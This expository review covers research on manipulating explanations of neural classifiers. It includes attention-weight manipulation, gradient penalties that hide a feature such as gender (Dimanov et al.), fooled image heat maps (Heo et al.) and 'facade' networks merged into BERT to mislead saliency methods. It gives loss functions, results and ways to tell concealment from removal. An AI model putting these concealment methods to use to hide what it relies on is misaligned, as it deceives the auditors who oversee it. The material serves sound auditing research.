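Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote *Attention is not not Explanation* in reply to Jain and Wallace. They found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the experiments that replaced the attention weights.

Their first objection is that the model never produced those weights. The parameters that compute attention were trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace chose weights without using those parameters. They also searched for new weights separately for each text, which gave them a great deal of freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result. Jain and Wallace had conceded that a model's own attention parameters might make the alternative weights unlikely.

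The other objection is that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. If a review contains both "terrible" and "boring", either word might justify a negative prediction, so a map that highlights one isn't false because another map could highlight the other. This defence is weaker for an auditor who needs to know whether the model used "Ms.", because a map can show one sufficient reason while omitting another.

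Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on LSTM classifiers. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. The highest possible F1 is 1.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on all positions, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Shuffling the weights is bound to have little effect where equal weights work just as well, so the result is not evidence about attention in models that need it. The paper dropped two news datasets for this reason.

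Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention varies without any manipulation. Attention was stable on short film reviews, but on hospital notes for patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter evaluated the attention weights themselves by taking them from an LSTM and fixing them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, the simpler network should perform well. The last row uses weights from the fourth test, in which they trained an LSTM with their loss for changing attention.

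| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the simpler network learned on its own, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The manipulated LSTM's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. On the anaemia data they did as well as the ordinary LSTM's weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to class imbalance and the smaller change in attention there.

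However, the diagnostic measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the LSTM relied on them. A map that omits "Ms." and highlights "surgical" could pass the diagnostic on the occupation task, because a model can classify most of the biographies without gender words. Pruthi and colleagues did not run this diagnostic on their penalised models.

The fourth test also indicates how far training can change attention before performance suffers. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models with a JSD above 0.4 from the original attention and no loss in F1. How much F1 fell beyond that point depended on the dataset. On the diabetes notes, it fell to 0.690 at a JSD of about 0.65, while on IMDb it was 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615, practically the same as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but less easy than the search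 for each separate text had suggested.

### What trained manipulation adds

The objection about replaced weights does not apply to the penalised models of Pruthi and colleagues, because those models compute the misleading weights themselves for every text.

The LSTMs that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained also have this property. But if one of them had learned to use different words from the original model, its attention map might be accurate even though it differs from the original's. Pruthi and colleagues used tasks that require certain words, which largely rules out that possibility, though less firmly for the occupation task.

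Together, the experiments show that a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it little attention, even in its genuine weights. They don't settle whether low attention is informative in ordinary models, which Pruthi and colleagues call an "open and ill-defined question". They add that any insight from ordinary attention would depend on knowing the model's training objective.

This condition is hard for an outsider to verify, because the finished weights do not record the loss that produced them. Even a true statement about the loss may not be enough, because attention varies between training runs. A developer could train many models with an ordinary loss and release the one with the least attention on "she". Some training objectives that are not meant to deceive also affect what a map shows. Pruthi and colleagues mention models whose attention is trained to match human eye movements.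 Maps from such a model will look sensible to people partly because it was trained to attend to the words people look at.

A map that highlights "she" is more useful to the auditor, because a developer who wants to hide a model's use of gender would have no reason to add attention to that word. The map doesn't prove that the model relies on "she", since a word can receive a large weight and contribute little, but it gives the auditor a specific word to test by swapping it for another.

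### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results "should provide pause" to anyone who expects attention to give one true, faithful account of a model. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation, and as a sign that a model has learned something about which words matter. Neither claim helps an auditor checking a model from a developer who may be dishonest, because a map can be plausible and highlight useful words while omitting the word she is looking for.

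Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all studied small classifiers with one or two attention layers, and none tested a transformer. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads, or in lower layers, may behave differently. Present-day language models mix information from different words in every layer, and this mixing made attention least reliable in the small models. A single layer's weights seem unlikely to be a better guide in present-day models, but the 2019 results don't prove this.

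The 2025 tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues on long prompts and the 2026 thesis on varied explanations give little reason to trust attention maps from current models more than those from a BiLSTM. Maps from current models therefore need the same independent check, even if the developer is honest.

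## Fine-tuning a model so that its gradients miss a feature

An auditor may prefer gradients to attention maps, which can mislead, but a gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Many inputs never change by tiny amounts. An applicant's record lists gender as 0 or 1, and a biography contains either "Ms." or "Mr." A developer can fine-tune a finished model (train it further) until tiny changes no longer affect the output but changing "Ms." to "Mr." still does.

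### A slope of zero at both values

Suppose a model receives 0 for women and 1 for men, and its output depends on this number $x$ as follows:

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3, \qquad f'(x) = 6x(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 for women and 1 for men, so gender alone decides it. But the slope $f'$ is zero at both inputs and reaches its maximum of 1.5 halfway between them, where no real input lies. Gradient saliency uses only the slope at the real input, so it gives gender a score of zero for everybody. The gradient of the loss is also zero because it has the same slope as a factor.

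The slopes in between have to average 1, because the output rises by 1 over a distance of 1. Integrated Gradients adds up these slopes, so with a baseline of 0 it gives gender a score of 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, whose input equals the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the scores are 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. LIME would also detect the difference if its samples included both values. A model that is flat only at its real inputs should therefore hide the feature from plain gradients, but not from methods that test the model farther from those inputs.

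Words are separate points too, since no text produces an embedding partway between those of "Ms." and "Mr.". If the output follows the curve above along the straight line between the two embeddings, swapping the titles reverses the answer even though the gradient along that line is zero at both ends. To hide a token from the usual score, the developer only needs to flatten the model along the direction of that token's embedding. The score multiplies the token's gradient by its embedding, so it is zero whenever slightly lengthening or shortening the embedding leaves the output unchanged.

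### A penalty on the gradient of one feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, lowered the gradient deliberately. They took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it with an additional term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $n$ is the number of people in the training data, and $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s value for the target feature $j$, such as gender. The sum is large if small changes to anyone's gender value would affect the loss. Because the sum uses absolute values, training pushes equally hard on large and small gradients, which drives many of them to almost zero.

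The coefficient $\alpha$ was 3 in all experiments, though values between about 0.1 and 10 also worked. With a much smaller $\alpha$, the gradients hardly changed. With a much larger one, the classifier ignored its inputs and always gave the same answer.

Dimanov and colleagues used four tabular datasets: Adult (income), German (credit), Bank (marketing) and COMPAS (reoffending). The target features were age, gender, race and marital status, which gave ten combinations of dataset and feature. The classifiers were feed-forward networks with zero to nine hidden layers. The researchers then computed six kinds of explanation, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They ranked the features for each person, because a manipulation that only shrank every score would not make gender look less important than the other features.

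The table shows the results for gender on the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

| Explanation | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | People with gender in the top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
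| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. The ranks also fell on test data, so the effect extended beyond the people in the training set.

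Dimanov and colleagues describe the change in accuracy as small. The next table gives their averages across network depths, with a range for datasets that have several target features.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost, training (points) | Accuracy lost, test (points) | Predictions changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.4–2.8 | 2.7–3.1 | 10.3–10.7% |
| Bank | 1.7–1.8 | 2.2–2.3 | 7.4–7.5% |
| COMPAS | 1.5–2.2 | 2.7–3.2 | 18.4–19.0% |
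| German | 6.1–7.4 | 4.2–5.8 | 15.9–17.7% |

Fine-tuning changed the classifiers more than the net loss of accuracy suggests. For gender on Adult, it changed 10.3% of the test predictions and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. With two classes, every changed prediction switches between right and wrong, so about 6.5% of people lost a correct prediction and 3.8% gained one. On COMPAS, nearly one defendant in five received a different prediction. An auditor who sees only the fine-tuned version would not notice these changes.

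### Redirecting the heat maps of image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers in a similar way. They motivate the work with the example of a developer who finds that an income model relies on race and sex, and changes the explanation instead of the model. In a small demonstration on the Adult data, they produced a classifier whose explanation no longer showed race and sex as important, with essentially the same accuracy.

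Their main experiments used three networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The penalty applied to the heat map itself, which was made with either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to show the important regions of an image. LRP passes the class score back through the network and gives each position a positive or negative share.

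Heo and colleagues tried four penalties:

- Location fooling moves the highlighted area to a fixed place, such as the border of the image.
- Top-*k* fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that the original model's map ranked highest.
- Centre-mass fooling shifts the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible from its original position.
- Active fooling exchanges the maps for two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

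Top-*k* fooling is the closest to hiding a gender word. For image $i$, let $h_{ij}$ be the score of pixel $j$ and $P_i$ the set of pixels that originally ranked in the top *k* per cent. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in P_i}|h_{ij}|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table shows the percentage of images on which each manipulation succeeded, according to thresholds that Heo and colleagues set themselves. They measured active fooling on 200 composite pictures and the other kinds on 10,000 ordinary ones. A range covers the two exchanged classes.

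| Manipulation | Map in the penalty | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Top-*k* | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Top-*k* | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Centre-mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Active | LRP | 94.5–95.0 | 31.5–34.0 | 0 |
| Active | Grad-CAM | 1.0–70.0 | 76.0–87.5 | 0–4.0 |

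Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on average and by 3.1 at most. Hiding the important pixels worked on every network, but producing a specific false explanation was much less reliable and failed on DenseNet121.

Fooling one kind of map did not always fool another. When top-*k* fooling targeted LRP, it also succeeded against Grad-CAM on 31.5% to 62.3% of images, depending on the network. When it targeted Grad-CAM, it also succeeded against LRP on 1.9% to 30.9%. An auditor who computes several kinds of map is therefore more likely to see the original pattern, unless the developer has trained the model to fool all of them.

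SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, was harder to manipulate. To get a convincing false map from VGG19, Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of around 10 points in top-five accuracy, the share of inputs whose true class is among the model's five highest-ranked answers. This fits the example of the curve, since a model can be made flat at single points with little loss of accuracy, but if it is flat over a whole neighbourhood, it can't respond to anything that varies within it.

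### Hidden reliance or lost reliance?

A feature's low attribution score is misleading only if the model still relies on that feature. Heo and colleagues checked this for DenseNet121 after top-*k* fooling of Grad-CAM. They altered parts of 10,000 images step by step, starting with the regions that the original model's map ranked highest, and recorded how far the prediction score dropped. The scores of the original and manipulated models dropped almost identically. When they followed the manipulated model's map instead, both scores dropped less than when they altered regions in random order. The manipulated model evidently still used much the same regions, and its map highlighted regions that mattered less than random ones. They report this check for only one combination of network and manipulation, but it measures reliance directly.

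The evidence from Dimanov and colleagues is more ambiguous, because their penalty covers only plain gradients at people's real values. If the classifiers had only become flat at those values, as in the curve, the other explanations should still have detected gender. But gender also fell to around rank 11 or 12 with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The researchers approximated SHAP with Expected Gradients, which averages the gradients along lines from many baselines. When the baselines come from the data, many of the lines for a man start at a woman's record, so a large difference between the classifier's outputs at the two ends would have produced a large score. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, also ranked gender much lower. Fine-tuning therefore probably removed a good part of the classifiers' reliance on gender.

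This argument has some gaps. The ranks are relative, so gender can fall in rank while still having some influence. The lines in Integrated Gradients also change all features together and pass through combinations that no real person has, where the classifier may behave differently. But the three methods are so different that these gaps are unlikely to account for all their results.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned classifiers still used the target features. For comparison, they trained other classifiers with the target feature held constant, so that it carried no information. Across the datasets, the fine-tuned classifiers with five hidden layers were significantly more accurate than the comparison classifiers, and the advantage tended to grow with depth.

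The trend with depth makes sense. A classifier with no hidden layer gives each feature one fixed coefficient $w_j$, and the gradient of its loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}} = (p_i - y_i)\,w_j$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer, 0 or 1. If the predictions aren't perfect, the penalty can shrink the gradient only by shrinking $w_j$, which really does remove the feature's direct effect. A network with hidden layers can have different slopes in different places, so it has more room to conceal what it uses.

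However, the comparison with constant-feature classifiers is another retraining test, so it proves nothing if those classifiers did worse than they could have. This may have happened for race on COMPAS. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, also trained networks on COMPAS, which were 67.8% accurate with race and 68.5% without it, so race seems to have added nothing. The fine-tuning by Dimanov and colleagues lowered test accuracy by 2.7 points on average, so a well-trained network without race should have matched or beaten the fine-tuned ones. But the comparison between the two studies is inexact, because Rieger and colleagues used much smaller networks and only the records of Black and white defendants.

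Dimanov and colleagues also plotted the classifier's average output for each value of the target feature, with the other features averaged out. This is close to a swap test and would be the best evidence available. They conclude from the plots that fine-tuning can significantly change how a classifier responds to the feature. That conclusion fits a classifier that stopped relying on the feature at least as well as one that hid its reliance, since a classifier that only hid its reliance would respond to the two values much as before.

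Their measures of fairness don't settle the matter either. Some classifiers became less fair and others fairer, with no consistent pattern. In the conference version of the paper, unfairness by one measure, the rate at which deserving people get a good outcome, was much the same as if the feature had been removed. In an earlier workshop version by Dimanov and colleagues, the fine-tuned classifier was more often less fair than the original by that measure, and did not always resemble a classifier without the feature.

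A model can also be unfair to a group without using group membership. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that ignores age and assesses five loan applicants, one young and four older. It wrongly refuses the young person a loan but judges all four older people correctly. By some measures this is the greatest possible unfairness, yet an explanation that gave age a score of zero would be faithful. Auditors therefore can't infer fairness from low scores, though this example involves no hidden reliance.

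The fine-tuned classifiers probably lost much of their reliance on the target features, and their gradients may have missed some of the reliance that remained. The published figures don't show how much reliance falls into each group.

### The same penalty as a remedy for bias

Other researchers have used almost the same penalty to make models fairer. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, worked on a classifier that detects toxic comments. The ordinary version gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They penalised the squared Integrated Gradients scores $a_i$ of a list of identity terms $I$:

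$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

Afterwards the two probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%. Accuracy on about 32,000 Wikipedia comments was 95.8%, compared with 95.5% before.

Liu and Avci also inserted different identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentence templates. They added up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. With the penalty, this sum fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the equivalent sum for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.11. Since only the identity term varied within each template, the results are good evidence that the penalty removed most of the difference in how the classifier treated these terms.

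Penalising Integrated Gradients leaves less room for concealment than penalising plain gradients. For the curve with zero slope at both ends, the plain gradient penalty is already zero, so it does not change the model. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients score for a man is 1, and the penalty can lower it only by bringing the outputs for men and women closer together. This protection is weaker when the input has many words, because Integrated Gradients can attribute a combined effect to a neighbouring word.

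Rieger and colleagues penalised a different score, contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output into the part due to chosen words and the rest. They altered the film-review sentences used for training so that "she" indicated a positive review and "he" a negative one, then tested the model on sentences without this pattern. The penalty raised accuracy on test sentences with these pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%, so it had removed at least part of the false association.

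They also compared their method with a penalty on plain gradients, and the results depended strongly on the task. In one set of handwritten digit images, a grey patch in a corner indicated the digit during training but not in the test. An ordinary network was right 60.1% of the time, and the gradient penalty raised this to 99.0%. In another set, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images had inverted colours. An ordinary network was right only 0.2% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it relied on colour. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%.

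The difference is probably that the patch occupies its own pixels, while a digit's colour and shape share the same pixels. Gender in a biography combines the two cases. "Ms." has its own position in the text, but names and descriptions that the model needs for other reasons also carry information about gender.

The colour experiment shows that a model can still rely on a feature after being trained with a gradient penalty. Rieger and colleagues do not report whether the gradients became small, so the experiment does not quite prove that the reliance was hidden.

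They also show that increasing a feature's importance can make a model fairer than reducing it does. On COMPAS, they used their penalty to increase the importance of race. An ordinary network would have sent 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend to prison, and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race changed these rates to 44% and 23%, while increasing its importance changed them to 39% and 20%.

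### Telling removal from concealment

The same kind of penalty can remove a model's bias or only hide it, so an auditor can't tell from the training code which one happened, even if the developer meant to remove the bias. The auditor has to test the finished model. Suppose its score for "Ms." is near zero. If swapping the title changes almost no answers, the score is accurate, although the model may still use proxies. If the swap changes many answers, the score hides the model's reliance on the title.

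The hate speech experiments by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) include both explanations and swaps. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with an extra term for the scores of words that name a race, gender or religion:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}$$

They took the idea from Dimanov and colleagues but chose $\alpha$ by a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation texts, whereas Dimanov and colleagues had considered accuracy. They compared several explanation methods as the source of the scores, including attention, gradients and occlusion (the change in output after removing a word). The penalty substantially reduced differences between groups in how often the models missed hateful comments. For race, it also reduced the changes in prediction from swapping one group for another, so the models really did rely on race less. Most methods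 reduced accuracy only slightly.

They then tested whether explanations could still reveal the remaining bias. For BERT models trained with a penalty against racial bias, they correlated each text's score for the group words with the change in prediction when those words were swapped. Occlusion and the lengths of gradient vectors remained useful for finding the texts most affected. Attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Integrated Gradients also became less useful after training with gradient-based penalties.

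Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that some explanations remain effective after this kind of training. They suggest that Dimanov and colleagues concluded otherwise because they considered only the size of the scores, not how the scores relate to fairness.

For an auditor looking at a heat map, though, the size of the scores matters. If the penalty makes every score for a group word a hundred times smaller, the scores still rank the texts in the right order and the correlation is as high as before, but the word looks unimportant on each map. The auditor could use the remaining information only if she compared scores across many texts and had swap results to check them against.

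The researchers also weren't trying to deceive anyone. They selected models whose predictions depended less on the group, whereas a dishonest developer would select one with low scores and high accuracy, whether or not swapping the group changed its predictions.

### The cost of direct gradient training on text

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tried training a text model's gradients directly. They found in preliminary experiments that this "noticeably degraded model accuracy", but they give no figures and do not say which words they targeted.

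Low gradients alone don't seem to be the problem. The same study also fine-tuned BERT with a term that lowered the gradient scores of all tokens together. Even when combined with a second network, these models had an accuracy of 92.4% or 92.7% on film reviews, compared with 92.7% originally, and 90.2% or 90.3% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.7% originally. Lowering some words' scores relative to the others may be harder than lowering them all.

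The 2025 results on hate speech suggest another explanation: direct gradient training may reduce accuracy less when it can remove the model's reliance on the penalised words than when it has to hide it. A classifier doesn't need the name of a religious group to recognise most hateful comments, so it can lose much of its reliance on such words and remain accurate. If a task requires the penalised words, the model has to hide its use of them or make more mistakes.

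The gender identification task would be a good test, because pronouns define its labels. A developer could fine-tune an accurate BERT with a penalty on the pronouns' gradients. If the pronouns' gradient scores disappeared and accuracy stayed near 100%, the model would almost certainly still be relying on pronouns without its gradients showing it. If accuracy fell towards 82.3%, the best BERT achieved without pronouns, the penalty would have removed that reliance. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues avoided the risk of removing it by keeping the original model's predictions and adding a second network to supply misleading gradients.

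## Adding a second network with misleading gradients

Wang and colleagues left a working classifier unchanged and added the output of a small second network, which they call a facade model. The facade model barely affects the answer, but its gradients are large enough to overwhelm the classifier's. A classifier that relied on "Ms." therefore still relies on it.

### A tiny wave with a steep slope

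A function can have almost no effect on an output and still dominate its gradient. In the following invented model, one number represents each word. Let $u$ stand for "Ms." and $v$ for "the", and suppose both equal 1 in the text at hand:

$$F(u, v) = 2u + 0.01\,\sin\big(1000\,(v - 1)\big)$$

The term $2u$ is the original classifier and the sine wave is the facade. The wave is never higher than 0.01, so it can change an answer only if the original output was within 0.01 of the boundary between the classes. But it rises and falls about 159 times between $v = 0$ and $v = 1$, and its slope at $v = 1$ is 0.01 × 1000 = 10, compared with 2 for "Ms." Multiplying each slope by its input and normalising gives "Ms." 17% of the score and "the" 83%, although the output is almost the same for every value of $v$.

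Halving a wave's height and doubling its frequency keeps its slopes as steep, so a developer could, in principle, make the effect on the output as small as she likes without weakening the effect on the gradient.

A real facade's output can be far from zero, as long as the facade scores all the classes almost equally. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

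### Training the facade

The developer first chooses the positions that should look important. Wang and colleagues tried two options. One was the first word of the text, and the other was all stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of" (they used the list in NLTK, a text-processing toolkit). They then trained the facade $g$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

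where $A$ is the set of chosen positions and $a_j$ is the facade's own normalised gradient score at position $j$. The entropy $H$ is highest when the facade gives every class the same probability. With $\lambda_g = 1000$, as in the experiments, a facade that places 90% of its score on the first word and gives two classes 50% each has a loss of −900 − 0.69.

With these numbers, the loss gives far more weight to the gradients than to the uniform output. Entropy can lower the loss by at most 0.69 for two classes, and shifting another 0.07% of the score to the first word lowers it by more. The facades still learned to make near-uniform predictions. The loss depends on the gradient only through the share of the score at the chosen positions, not through the gradient's size, so it does not guarantee that the facade's gradient will outweigh another network's, which has to be tested by experiment.

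The developer then adds the two outputs:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f_{\text{orig}}(x) + g(x)$$

She can also fine-tune the original classifier beforehand to lower its gradients at all tokens, so that the facade has less to compete with. Wang and colleagues did this in some experiments, with one pass through the data and the loss

$$\lambda_{\text{rp}}\,\mathcal{L} + \sum_j \left| g_j \cdot x_j \right|$$

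where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\lambda_{\text{rp}}$ is 3, and $g_j$ and $x_j$ are again token $j$'s gradient and embedding.

The developer can join the two networks layer by layer into one ordinary-looking network that computes both side by side, because two separate networks combined only at their outputs would be easy to notice. Wang and colleagues joined classifiers based on the smaller BERT, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, to a facade transformer that uses vectors of 256. The joined model uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, like the larger BERT, and they could run it with code written for that model. They made preliminary attempts to disguise the join but did not study concealment in depth. They think the manipulation is difficult to detect from the weights, but they did not test whether an auditor could detect it.

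The method takes little compute. Each facade needed at most one pass through the training data, and training took under two hours for every model except the original inference classifier, which took about five.

### Effect on the predictions

The experiments covered four tasks. In the first two, the models judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they judged whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. The biographies had the same artificial gender imbalance as those of Pruthi and colleagues. In the fourth, question answering (SQuAD), the models had to find the answer to a question in a passage.

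The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. For question answering, the first figure is the share of answers that match exactly and the second is F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Sentiment | Inference | Biographies | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 77.0 / 85.2 |
| First-word facade alone | 48.5 | 32.9 | 68.4 | 0.0 / 8.0 |
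| Stop-word facade alone | 56.9 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 0.1 / 7.6 |
| Original plus first-word facade | 92.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 77.0 / 85.2 |
| Original plus stop-word facade | 92.2 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 73.4 / 83.3 |

On sentiment and inference, the facades' accuracy alone was close to chance, and combining them with the original model hardly changed the original model's accuracy. On biographies, the difference was one text out of 313. Question answering with the stop-word facade was the exception, with exact matches falling by 3.6 points.

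Wang and colleagues also found that the merged model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of the sentiment texts and 98% of the inference texts. This agreement is stronger evidence than unchanged accuracy that the merged model still relies on the same words. If two models agree on 99% of texts both before and after a word swap, the share of answers that the swap changes can differ between them by at most two percentage points. A swap test should therefore give almost the same result on the merged sentiment model as on the original.

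### Effect on saliency maps

The next table shows the percentage of validation texts in which the highest-scoring token was the first word or a stop word, depending on the facade. Each entry gives the result for the original model and then for the merged one.

| Task | Facade | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | first word | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
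| Sentiment | stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference | first word | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference | stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | first word | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Question answering | stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies | first word | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
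| Biographies | stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were badly misleading on every task except question answering, where the manipulation worked only about half the time. Integrated Gradients hardly changed in most cases.

The highest-scoring word is only part of a saliency map, however. On sentiment, the first word's average share of the plain gradient score rose from 6.2% to 67.8%, so almost a third of the score remained on other words. With the stop-word facade, the share of all other words fell from 75.8% to 21.9%, a drop by a factor of about three and a half. If the facade's gradients are small at those words, their ranking should stay much the same. An auditor who ignored the stop words and rescaled the scores of the rest might then recover much of the original map. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the ranking changed.

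SmoothGrad was nearly as easy to mislead as plain gradients, which also suggests that the slopes of real facades keep their direction over longer distances than those of the sine wave. On the sine wave, random noise of 0.01 in $v$ would spread SmoothGrad's copies of the input over several cycles, and their slopes would cancel almost completely.

The method also worked on recurrent networks (LSTMs). On the sentiment task, the first word had the highest plain gradient score in 2.1% of texts before the merger and 81.2% after it. With Integrated Gradients, that figure fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, but the first word's average share of the score rose from 5.2% to 18.1%.

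### Hiding gender pronouns

For the biographies, Wang and colleagues measured the average score of gender pronouns such as "he" and "her". They reused the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews, to see whether a developer could attach a ready-made facade to a classifier for another task. The percentages in the table compare the pronouns' score with an average token's.

| Method | Original | With the facade |
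|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.017 (15% above average) | 0.006 (56% below) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (17% above) | 0.007 (51% below) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 (43% above) | 0.023 (54% above) |

The facade removed about two thirds of the pronouns' plain gradient score without any training on biographies. With Integrated Gradients, their score rose slightly.

NLTK's standard list of stop words includes "he", "she" and "her", so a facade that raised all stop words equally would have made the pronouns more prominent. Most of the added score must have gone to other stop words. A developer who trained a facade to avoid pronouns could probably hide them better.

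There was also little in the original model's gradients to hide. A pronoun's plain gradient score was only 15% above that of an average token, which would hardly stand out on a map. Wang and colleagues did not swap the pronouns in these texts, so it is unknown how many predictions depended on them. The merged model very likely relied on pronouns as much as the original did, since their accuracy differed by only one biography.

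### Input reduction

Gradients are also used to search for the words a model needs. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which deletes the word with the lowest gradient-based score, recomputes the scores, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words should be the important ones.

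Even ordinary models often keep their answer when almost all of the input is removed. In one example, Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still found the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's F1 on such questions dropped from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the reduced versions. Nonsensical leftover words are therefore not evidence that a model has been manipulated.

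The stop-word facade greatly increased the share of stop words in the reduced texts on sentiment and inference, but had little effect on question answering. Wang and colleagues reduced the texts using a search that follows up to three possible reductions at a time. On sentiment, the share of stop words in the reduced texts rose from 16.5% to 56.9%, and the share of texts reduced to only stop words rose from 12.8% to 49.5%. On inference, the same shares rose from 10.0% to 54.7% and from 5.2% to 43.3%. On question answering, they rose from 16.9% to 20.5% and from 0.4% to 0.8%.

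The procedure checks that the merged model gives the same answer to the reduced text as to the full text, but this does not show that the remaining words determined the answer to the full text. A sentiment model has only two possible answers and must give one of them even to "the of a", so it will often repeat its original answer by chance.

### HotFlip

HotFlip uses gradients to find replacements that are likely to change a model's answer. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed it mainly for single characters, but it also works for words. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

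$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient at the current word. One gradient computation is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, so there is no need to query the model about each one.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same up to the new word. For the sine wave, the estimated increase in the output when $v$ moves from 1 to 2 is 10, but the real change is at most 0.01. A facade can therefore make HotFlip replace words that hardly matter.

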